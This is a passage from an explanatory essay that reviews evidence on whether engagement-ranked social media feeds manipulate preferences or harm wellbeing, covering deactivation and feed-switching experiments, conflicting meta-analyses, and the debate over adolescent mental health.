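Judging a feed by a person's starting preferences would mean counting every new taste as a failure. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A recommender evaluated against an old model of her preferences would keep showing her very little politics, which would serve her badly. Carroll and colleagues likewise do not want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

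Carroll and colleagues' baseline, which they call natural preference shifts, allows for change. Ideally, it would show how a person's preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content and had full control over how she changed. In practice, they use a random recommender, because it doesn't optimize for anything. But a random sample of a platform's posts is hardly neutral, because people write the kind of posts that the ranking rewards. The method would also flag someone who came to love jazz through good recommendations. It therefore works better as a warning than as a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless changes, and they treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate.

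Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of tampering depends on why the system made a recommendation, which fits the ordinary idea that a manipulator changes people for the manipulator's own ends. But the definition also counts a feed as exploiting tampering if it shows someone a dull guitar lesson because it predicts she will become a devoted player, and it excludes a myopic feed that makes her bitter by accident, though she may be much worse off.

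Another approach is to ask the users, but a person may give different answers before and after the change. Suppose a year of videos makes a man with little interest in politics furious about immigration. He would have been appalled by this beforehand, but now he is grateful that the videos made him pay attention. A woman who has come to love opera may also once have thought it pretentious. If we always accept the later answer, a feed can justify any change that makes people approve of it, but if we always accept the earlier one, we rule out any new taste that a person did not already want to have.

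A better question is whether people would still accept the change if they knew how and why it came about. The opera lover probably would, but the angry man might not if he learned that the feed kept showing him those videos because anger brought him back. He might also reply that the videos were true and that it doesn't matter why the feed showed them. To answer him, a critic would have to judge the videos as well as the feed.

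## What happens when people quit or the ranking is switched off?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stay off a platform and compare them with users who keep using it as usual. This tests whether the platform harms its users. To test the effect of the ranking, researchers have to change it for people who stay on the platform.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher wellbeing. After the payments ended, they used Facebook much less and put a lower monetary value on it, which suggests that some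 had overestimated what it was worth to them.

Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) report in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* that the experiment recruited 1,661 people. They and other academics then worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a version about twenty times as large.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run before the 2020 presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The control group was paid $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the experiments measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups knew the study was about deactivation,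 the people who quit for longer had less reason to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Quitting Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. The estimates adjust for this.

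The researchers tested 61 main outcomes, most of them political. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if quitting affected nothing, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The Facebook result had a corrected value of 0.002, well below the threshold of 0.05 they had set in advance. The Instagram result rose from 0.016 to 0.139, above the threshold. Roughly speaking, someone who accepted every result at least as strong as the Instagram one should expect about 14 percent of them to be false. A reader who cared only about emotional state from the start has some reason to prefer the uncorrected figure, but the Instagram effect is still less certain than the Facebook one.

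Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), and the estimate for every other group was less than half as large. People over 35 gained more than younger people from leaving Facebook. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four age and gender groups on Instagram were just short of statistical significance. Heavy users did not gain detectably more from quitting than light users, although one would expect them to if the harm grew with time spent.

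### How large is 0.06 standard deviations?

Quitting Facebook would move the person in the middle of 100 people ranked by emotional state up two or three places, and quitting Instagram would move them up one or two. The average effect is about the same as 4 in 100 people changing their survey answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with other differences in mood. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so quitting Facebook did about 22 percent as much good and quitting Instagram about 15 percent. Republicans in the sample were 0.48 SD happier than otherwise similar Democrats, a gap eight times the size of the Facebook effect. But the control group's mood was only 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and quitting either platform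 offset more than half of that drop.

An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that one person in ten improved by 0.6 SD, more than twice the average effect of a psychological intervention, while the other nine did not change. It isn't possible to tell which happened from the average alone. The second case would be much more worrying, and would be a reason to find out which people improved.

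### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 27 social media experiments, found an average effect on mental health that was not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalyzed the same data. They dropped seven experiments that had not asked people to stop or cut down, and split the rest by length. People felt worse in experiments that lasted less than a week and better in longer ones, perhaps because they miss the apps at first and feel the benefits later. An average over both groups of experiments could easily come out near zero.

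Other researchers chose different experiments and outcomes. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) included only experiments in which adults were supposed to stop completely, most often for seven days. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) also included experiments in which people cut down. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) looked only at depressive symptoms. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, covers several outcomes and restrictions of at least 24 hours. In the table, a positive number means that people were better off with less social media.

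| Meta-analysis | Studies | Outcome | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | Mental health | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of Ferguson's 27 | Mental health | −0.175 under a week, 0.156 for a week or longer |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | Positive feelings | 0.03 |
| | | Negative feelings | 0.01 |
| | | Life satisfaction | 0.03 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | Wellbeing | 0.17 |
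| May and colleagues | 10 | Depressive symptoms | 0.25 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | Depressive symptoms | 0.22 |
| | | Anxiety symptoms | 0.19 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lemahieu and colleagues found no significant effects, but their 95 percent confidence interval for life satisfaction runs from −0.17 to 0.22, which includes the effect of 0.17 that Burnell and colleagues found for wellbeing. Lemahieu and colleagues also left out depressive symptoms, for which the other researchers found some of their clearest improvements. And some people in their experiments did not stop using social media completely. In one experiment, only 13.7 percent stayed off for the full week, though participants cut their use by 83 percent on average.

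The length of the experiments probably explains some of the disagreement, but the evidence is mixed. The 2026 preprint found larger effects on depressive symptoms in longer experiments, while Lemahieu and colleagues found no relationship between length and any of their outcomes. Long and short experiments usually also differ in who takes part and which apps they give up. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different lengths. It found no effect on daily wellbeing from one, two, three or four weeks away, but it had only 130 participants in five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In another experiment, people limited themselves to ten minutes a day for nine weeks, again with no effect on wellbeing.

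The larger pooled effects come from much smaller experiments than the ones before the 2020 election, which 31,282 people completed. Burnell and colleagues pooled 5,544 participants, and the 2026 preprint pooled 7,160, so neither can include the election experiments. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results, although May and colleagues adjusted for this. Participants in the small experiments also usually know they are the ones giving something up, and may expect to feel better. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a review of 23 studies, rated 22 as low quality, largely because of selection bias and lack of blinding.

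The larger figures could still be right for the people in those experiments, most of whom were college-aged and many of whom gave up several apps at once. The election experiments included adults of all ages and tested the effect of leaving a single app. The best available estimate of that effect is 0.04 to 0.06 SD. Leaving all social media may well have a larger effect, but the evidence for that is weaker.

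The 2026 preprint estimates that a short-term reduction in social media use worldwide could plausibly relieve 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates to the whole world from experiments that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mainly involved college-age people. An experiment now under way in 23 countries should show whether the effects are similar elsewhere. Even if they are, that would not justify applying adult results to children. ScienceBlog reports that none of 40 randomized experiments on restricting social media included anyone under 16.

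### Quitting removes the whole product

Besides the ranked feed, someone who deactivates Facebook loses her friends' photos, her groups, the advertisements and the habit of checking for likes, and any of these could explain a better mood. (Participants in the election experiments could still use Messenger and WhatsApp.)

The effect of quitting also depends on what people do instead. The researchers tracked phone use for between a quarter and a third of participants. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, and their total time did not detectably fall. They moved to TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsers and other apps, several of which also rank by engagement. In effect, the Instagram experiment compared Instagram with the apps that replaced it. If every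 engagement-ranked feed were equally harmful, an experiment where people swapped one for another would find no effect, however great the harm.

Evidence also suggests that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived on their campus. Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking by engagement cannot have caused the decline, and the finding supports the claim that social media does harm but not the claim that optimizing for a proxy causes it.

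### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the ranking more directly in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. During the 2020 election, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them, so the ranking was increasing engagement, as Meta had designed it to.

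With the chronological feed, people saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. So Meta's ranking had been filtering out some untrustworthy content while it held people's attention. Because this comparison tests everything the ranking does at once, the good and bad effects may partly cancel out.

The change had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarization. In related experiments with Meta, researchers reduced the number of reshared posts or the amount of content from politically like-minded sources. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

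Critics have since questioned the comparison because Meta took temporary measures around the election to limit misinformation in its ranked feeds. If the ranked feed had less misinformation than usual during the experiment, the results may understate the harm that ranking does at other times, though they would still be correct for the feeds Meta ran that autumn. Any experiment on a commercial feed has a version of this problem, since a company can change its ranking halfway through without telling the researchers.

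### Switching the ranking on at X

Switching ranking off for people who have used it for years may not reveal how it had already affected them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested both switching it off and switching it on. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 had been using the ranked one.

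Among people who started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one used X more and moved toward conservative positions on several issues. About 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Hostility toward the other party and the party people said they supported did not change.

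Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. This group was three times the size of the other one, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. If switching the ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.017 SD, and the margin of error is far too narrow to include such a fall.

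Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations, and it favored conservative posts over liberal ones. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the ranking off would not undo those follows. After seven weeks, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

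Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted differently. They were older, better educated and more frequent users than the rest. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they wanted over what they read.

Either way, the experiment is some of the best evidence that a commercial ranking system can change people's opinions within weeks. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect from slanted videos, but they tested only one session. The experiment also helps explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the ranking off.

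The study does not establish that optimizing engagement caused the shift to the right. The ranked posts had far more likes, reposts and comments than the chronological ones, which is what engagement ranking should produce. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The shift is also not a harm in itself, though a critic might object to X having this much influence over voters.

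Switching the ranking on or off did not significantly change wellbeing. The published estimates imply that switching it off could have improved wellbeing by at most about 0.03 SD, which is less than the estimated benefit of quitting either Facebook or Instagram. Switching it on could have worsened wellbeing by as much as 0.10 SD without the experiment detecting it. Seven weeks with a chronological feed therefore did little or nothing to improve the average X user's wellbeing, but the ranking may have harmed people when they first started using it.

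### Moving hostile posts up or down

A more targeted approach changes the position of one kind of post and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight, as about one in ten did.

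The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Result compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
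| Warmth toward the other party after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two degrees is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder toward each other. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. A day after the experiment ended, participants' reports of their emotions over the past week did not differ significantly.

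Guess and colleagues may have found no effect on polarization because a chronological feed changes many things at once. Facebook users in that experiment saw fewer uncivil posts but more political ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how often users saw the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility, showing some users more of them and others fewer.

Piccardi and colleagues did not change X's ranking objective, so their result shows only that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile, whatever put those posts in the feed. Blaming engagement ranking also requires evidence that it promotes such posts. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter supports this, as it found more hostility toward the reader's political opponents in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues' evidence is less direct. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts,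 but hostile political posts did not draw more than moderate ones.

They suggest that a platform could move hostile posts down the feed without losing much engagement, because they found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But companies act on much smaller differences than this experiment could detect. With fewer hostile posts, the share of posts that people reposted fell from 0.74 to 0.46 percent, and the share they liked fell from 4.96 to 4.15 percent. Both drops could be due to chance, but if they were real, a company that rejects changes for reducing engagement by a fraction of a percent would reject this one. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts for six weeks, people did spend less time on the platforms.

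### Friends, creators and years of use

All of these experiments randomly assign individuals while almost everyone else keeps using the platform as usual, so they don't measure effects that depend on what other people do.

Suppose that using a platform lowers a person's wellbeing by a, and that having everyone around her use it lowers her wellbeing by a further b:

gain if she quits alone = a

gain if everyone quits = a + b

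A deactivation experiment estimates only a, the effect of quitting while your friends stay, and not b, the added effect of your friends quitting too. If a is 0.06 SD and b is 0.10, everyone would gain 0.16 if they all quit together. If b is −0.10, perhaps because friends on the platform organize parties that people who have quit still hear about, everyone would lose 0.04. The experiment would measure 0.06 in both cases. When Facebook arrived at a college, it affected whole groups of friends at once, so Braghieri and colleagues' estimate of 0.085 should include some of b. But Facebook has changed so much since 2005 that we can't find today's b by subtracting the later deactivation estimate from theirs. The collective traps that Bursztyn and colleagues found suggest that b could be large for students.

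Experiments on individual users also leave creators' incentives as they were. A columnist who gets hundreds of replies by demanding a ban on bicycles will keep demanding one if a few thousand of X's users switch to a chronological feed. Those users see fewer of the posts that the ranking promotes, but the posts they do see still come from people who write for the ranked feed. If X switched everyone over, the columnist might write about something else, but the result would not necessarily be better, since a chronological feed rewards frequent posting.

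Deactivation experiments can underestimate a platform's harm, because a few weeks away cannot reverse everything that years of use may have done. Someone who lost touch with his friends over a decade of evening scrolling will not get them back in five weeks without Facebook, so an experiment would miss most of that harm. Experiments can also overstate the benefit of quitting, since some of it may come from the novelty of a break and fade within months.

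The people who volunteer are unusual too. Fewer than 1 percent of the users Meta invited to the election experiments completed them, and everyone who did was willing to leave for $25 a week, so the study excluded anyone who valued Facebook or Instagram more than that. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the platforms' users on traits such as race, education, party and time spent, but they could not adjust for how much people would miss the app.

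A platform could answer more of these questions by giving whole cities a different ranking for a year or two. Many of a person's friends would then have the same ranking, and local newspapers and politicians would have a reason to change what they post. Outside researchers can pay a few thousand people to change their settings, but only the company can change the ranking for a whole city.

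## Did social media cause the decline in adolescent mental health?

Adolescents in many Western countries became more depressed and anxious during the 2010s, as smartphones made social media available to them all day. Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch of New York University are among the best-known advocates of the view that social media caused much of this. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they separate two questions that people often confuse. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use of social media is reasonably safe for adolescents today. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the decline in adolescent mental health that followed.

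A platform could harm some of its users today without having caused much of the earlier decline in adolescent mental health. Similarly, trampolines injure children every year, but they could explain a doubling in broken arms only if far more children had started using them.

Haidt and Rausch call their chapter "the case for the prosecution" and ask readers to decide like a civil jury, on the balance of the evidence. They argue that if society wrongly judges the platforms unsafe, children merely wait a few years for an account, but if it wrongly judges them safe, millions of children are left ill. Some experts reply that age limits also do harm by cutting off young people who benefit from online contact. Weighing these harms may justify acting on incomplete evidence, but it does not make it more likely that social media caused the decline.

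### Heavy use and depression

In a Pew Research Center survey, 25 percent of American teenage girls and 14 percent of boys said social media hurt their mental health, while 10 percent of all teenagers said it helped. Haidt and Rausch compare these reports to people's knowledge of their own food allergies, since some effects appear within minutes and users have many chances to notice them. That is a good reason to believe a girl who says an app keeps her awake, but a weaker reason to trust her account of what caused her depression, which can build up over months and have several causes.

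Surveys also link depression to hours of use. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. For girls, the ratio was 2.65. A 2022 meta-analysis found that the odds of depression rose by 13 percent with each extra daily hour. At that rate, five extra hours a day would multiply the odds by 1.13⁵ ≈ 1.84, so if 15 in 100 non-users were depressed, about 25 in 100 five-hour users would be.

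More social media use goes with more depression among teenagers. We would expect this if social media caused depression, but also if unhappy teenagers spent more time on their phones.

### How one study produced two verdicts

In 2022, Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall wellbeing. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, cited the analysis prominently in their report on social media and adolescent health. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then cited that report to defend the company before the US Senate. But Haidt and Rausch point out that Hancock's analysis also found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

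The figures are compatible because the overall measure combined depression and anxiety with social wellbeing, enjoyment and a sense of purpose, and opposite correlations can cancel out in an average. For example, if social media use had a correlation of −0.15 with good mood and +0.17 with feeling connected to friends (invented numbers), the average would be 0.01. Counting friendships makes sense when judging whether social media is good for people overall, but a question about depression is better answered by looking at depression separately.

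The two sides also disagree about whether a correlation of 0.13 is small, though a critic's claim that the association is tiny and an advocate's claim that heavy users face nearly double the risk can both fit the same data. Squaring the correlation gives 0.017, so differences in use account for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression. But if use and depression both follow a bell curve, the same correlation makes the heaviest-using fifth of teenagers about 1.8 times as likely as the lightest-using fifth to be among the most depressed 15 percent.

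Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two prominent critics of the case against social media, argued in 2019 that the associations between digital technology and adolescent wellbeing were too small to justify changing policy. Their measures of wellbeing included whether a child "shares readily with other children". Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalyzed the data, looking only at social media use and symptoms of depression and anxiety. They found an association of about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, where a negative number means heavier users were worse off.

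Narrowing an analysis can also mislead, because researchers who choose the sex, technology and outcome after seeing the results can end up with whichever combination looks worst by chance. Here the choices match the hypothesis in dispute, which reduces that worry but doesn't remove it.

### Which came first?

Researchers can follow the same teenagers over time to see whether heavy use comes before depression or after it. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy users later had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Two analyses of another large American study, which follows children through adolescence, also support Haidt and Rausch. In one, increases in social media use preceded increases in depression, and in the other, earlier symptoms did not predict later use.

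The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that the associations researchers find over time suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more often or in different ways. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not show this. They say that one measured emails and direct messages instead of time on social media, another found that distress did not predict use, and the third found that it did so only in girls, along with evidence of an effect in the other direction. They also acknowledge a 2025 study in which social media use did not predict later symptoms in boys or girls.

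Even if heavy social media use comes before depression, something else may have caused both. For example, if a girl's friends drop her in September, the loss could lead her to spend more time online in October and to be depressed by December.

### When Facebook and fast internet arrived

Natural experiments partly avoid this problem by using differences in access that teenagers did not choose. In their study of Facebook's spread across American colleges, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that were still waiting:

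effect = (change at colleges with Facebook) − (change at colleges without it)

If distress rose by 5 points at the first group of colleges and by 2 at the second (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 3 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the colleges equally, such as a national election. The study found harm, but Haidt and Rausch concede that Facebook was then a text-based website for college students, who used it on computers. Ten years later, teenagers were using a very different product on their phones.

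Other studies, in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young people, and more among women and girls. Fast internet also brings games, films and pornography into the home, and can bring jobs to the area. But one American study covering 2000 to 2008 found that fast internet improved wellbeing and reduced suicides. The researchers attributed this mainly to a stronger local economy.

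Some of the details support Haidt and Rausch's interpretation. In England, the harm was greatest among heavy users and was associated with social networking sites in particular. In *World Happiness Report 2026*, which also contains Haidt and Rausch's chapter, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 30 European countries that used local internet speeds to estimate the effect of internet use on wellbeing. The effect was strongly negative for Generation Z, close to zero for Generation X and slightly positive for baby boomers. This method works only if internet speed affects wellbeing solely through internet use, which would not be true if faster connections also brought better jobs.

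### Experiments and Project Mercury

Experiments avoid most of these difficulties, but few involve young adolescents. In large experiments before the 2020 American election, Allcott and colleagues found that adults who quit Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better. Haidt and Rausch rely on the larger effects in Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which restricting social media improved depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. These figures exclude results that Burnell and colleagues considered problematic. With those results included, depression improved by 0.22 and anxiety by only 0.17.

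Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media harms mental health, found an average effect of 0.088 in his meta-analysis, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine claims of causation because the interval included zero, but it also included Burnell and colleagues' estimate for depression. The interval is too wide to rule out either no effect or the benefit that Haidt and Rausch expect.

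Recent trials with young people are encouraging but limited. In a 2025 experiment with 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, those randomly assigned to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues offered 373 people aged 18 to 24 a week without social media, and 295 accepted. Their depression symptoms fell by 24.8 percent and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1 percent, while loneliness did not change significantly. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to the break, so the people who accepted may have been those most ready to feel better, and some might have improved that week anyway. Their total screen time did not fall, so less time on their phones does not explain the improvement.

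In 2020, Meta also ran an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury, in which randomly selected users deactivated Facebook for a week. These users "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison," according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project and did not publish the results.

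The documents came to light through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms. The districts' lawyers described them in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief asking a federal court in California to let the case go to trial. According to the filing, Meta internally blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. A staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

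According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot for a larger project. It was meant to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people report feeling better because they expect to, and Stone said Meta stopped because they could not.

The same objection applies to many of the published experiments, but it doesn't show that expectations caused the improvement in Project Mercury. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how large the effects were and how the researchers tested for expectations. The underlying documents are not public, and Meta has asked the court to strike them. Press accounts do not describe the participants as adolescents. For now, the study adds little to the larger published experiments as evidence of harm.

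### From individual harm to a national trend

Haidt and Rausch argue that social media harms so many adolescents that the damage must show up in national statistics. Besides depression and anxiety, they count direct harms such as bullying, sexual harassment and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. They put the number of American victims at more than ten million a year.

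Some of Haidt and Rausch's figures are rough. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million victims a week, though 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. They also assume that the rate for Instagram users aged 13 to 15 holds for everyone aged 10 to 19 on any platform. But even a much lower rate would mean a very large number of victims. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience direct harms each year.

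For depression, they use a wellbeing questionnaire with an average score of about 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7 percent of people score below 41. If less social media raised everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, that share would fall by about a third, to 5.0 percent. The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the size of the effect. With an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the estimate for adults who quit Facebook, the share would fall by only about a ninth, to 6.8 percent.

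The British survey is also consistent with social media having been either a major or a minor cause of the past rise in depression. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users, with 2.65 times the light users' risk of depression. If heavy use caused all of this extra risk, and everyone else had the same risk as light users, then heavy use increased depression among girls by 0.25 × 1.65 ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent. If heavy use caused only a third of the extra risk, these girls would have had 2.1 times the risk even without it, and the increase would be only about 11 percent.

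Haidt and Rausch think estimates for individuals may be too low, because social media also changed how teenagers spend time together. A girl without an account still loses out if her friends stay home with their phones. They also argue that harm during puberty could last longer. They cite research led by Orben, who found that social media use was most strongly associated with poor wellbeing at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Both arguments are plausible, but short experiments on individual adults cannot test either.

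### Countries without a decline

If social media caused the decline, we would expect similar declines wherever young people use it heavily. Helliwell and colleagues report that young people's wellbeing has fallen both absolutely and relative to adults in only two of ten world regions. One is Western Europe, and the other consists of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Young people in Latin America use social media heavily and have high wellbeing. Use is also heavy in the Middle East and North Africa, where youth wellbeing has not fallen.

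Haidt and Rausch instead cite the international PISA survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. The results differ partly because Helliwell and colleagues looked at everyone under 25 and compared 2023–2025 with 2006–2010, which could hide a three-year fall among 15-year-olds.

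The association with heavy use also varies by region. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost one point lower, out of ten, than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap for boys there was almost half a point. In the other 35 countries, the girls' gap was about half as large and the boys' gap was essentially zero. Perhaps the same hours online do more harm where teenagers have less support offline. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but differences in use do not account for the large drops in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

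A sense of belonging at school may matter more than social media use. For girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, moving from low to high belonging was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain from moving from high to low social media use. Other possible causes include money worries, anxiety about climate change and greater awareness of mental illness. If doctors and parents recognize depression more often, diagnoses will rise even if the illness does not become more common. That could affect studies based on hospital records, though it would not explain a rise in suicides.

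Przybylski and his colleague Matti Vuorre have compared the spread of Facebook and the internet with wellbeing in many countries and have not found a general pattern of harm. Their critics say they combined different ages, years and countries, which hid the harm to teenage girls. Przybylski and Vuorre reply in *Where Science Meets Discourse* that they estimated results separately for each country and, in one study, for each year. They acknowledge that Facebook chose the 72 countries in one of their datasets and put everyone aged 13 to 34 in a single group. They also acknowledge that their global estimates of mental illness come partly from statistical models, whose results differ from American government figures on self-harm. Their work is evidence against the idea that social media makes whole populations unhappy wherever it spreads, but it could easily miss harm to 13-year-old girls.

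### Three official reports with few sources in common

Official bodies have also disagreed. In 2023, the US Surgeon General's Office found too little evidence to conclude that social media was "sufficiently safe" for children, and called for policies to limit their access. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media is not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people. The National Academies found that social media can both harm and improve adolescents' health, but that the research did not support the claim that it "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level." They advised against strict age limits.

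These conclusions are compatible. The Surgeon General's Office asked whether anyone had shown that the platforms were safe, while the National Academies asked whether anyone had shown that the platforms had changed population-wide health, and the answer to both questions can be no. Haidt and Rausch similarly argue, in discussing Zuckerberg's testimony, that a finding about national trends does not show that a product is safe for each teenager who uses it.

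Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, found that the three bodies had relied on largely different research. Of the 617 journal articles they cited, only four, less than 1 percent, appeared in all three sets of reports. This is partly because the Surgeon General's Office cited only 64 journal articles and the National Academies 527, so the overlap could hardly have been more than about 12 percent. But the three bodies chose similar kinds of studies, and Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski think the bodies reached different conclusions mainly because they interpreted and presented the research differently.

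They found that some citations did not support the claims attached to them. The APA wrote that infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user moves down the page, is particularly risky for young people, but the study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers and drew no conclusions about social media. Przybylski is a party to the wider dispute, but readers can check these citations.

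### How much of this is about ranking?

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski report that, of the 355 cited articles that dealt mainly with social media, 82 percent did not name a platform and only 16.6 percent used methods that could plausibly support a causal conclusion. Even the studies with better methods rarely isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

| Evidence | What researchers compared | What else could explain the result |
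|---|---|---|
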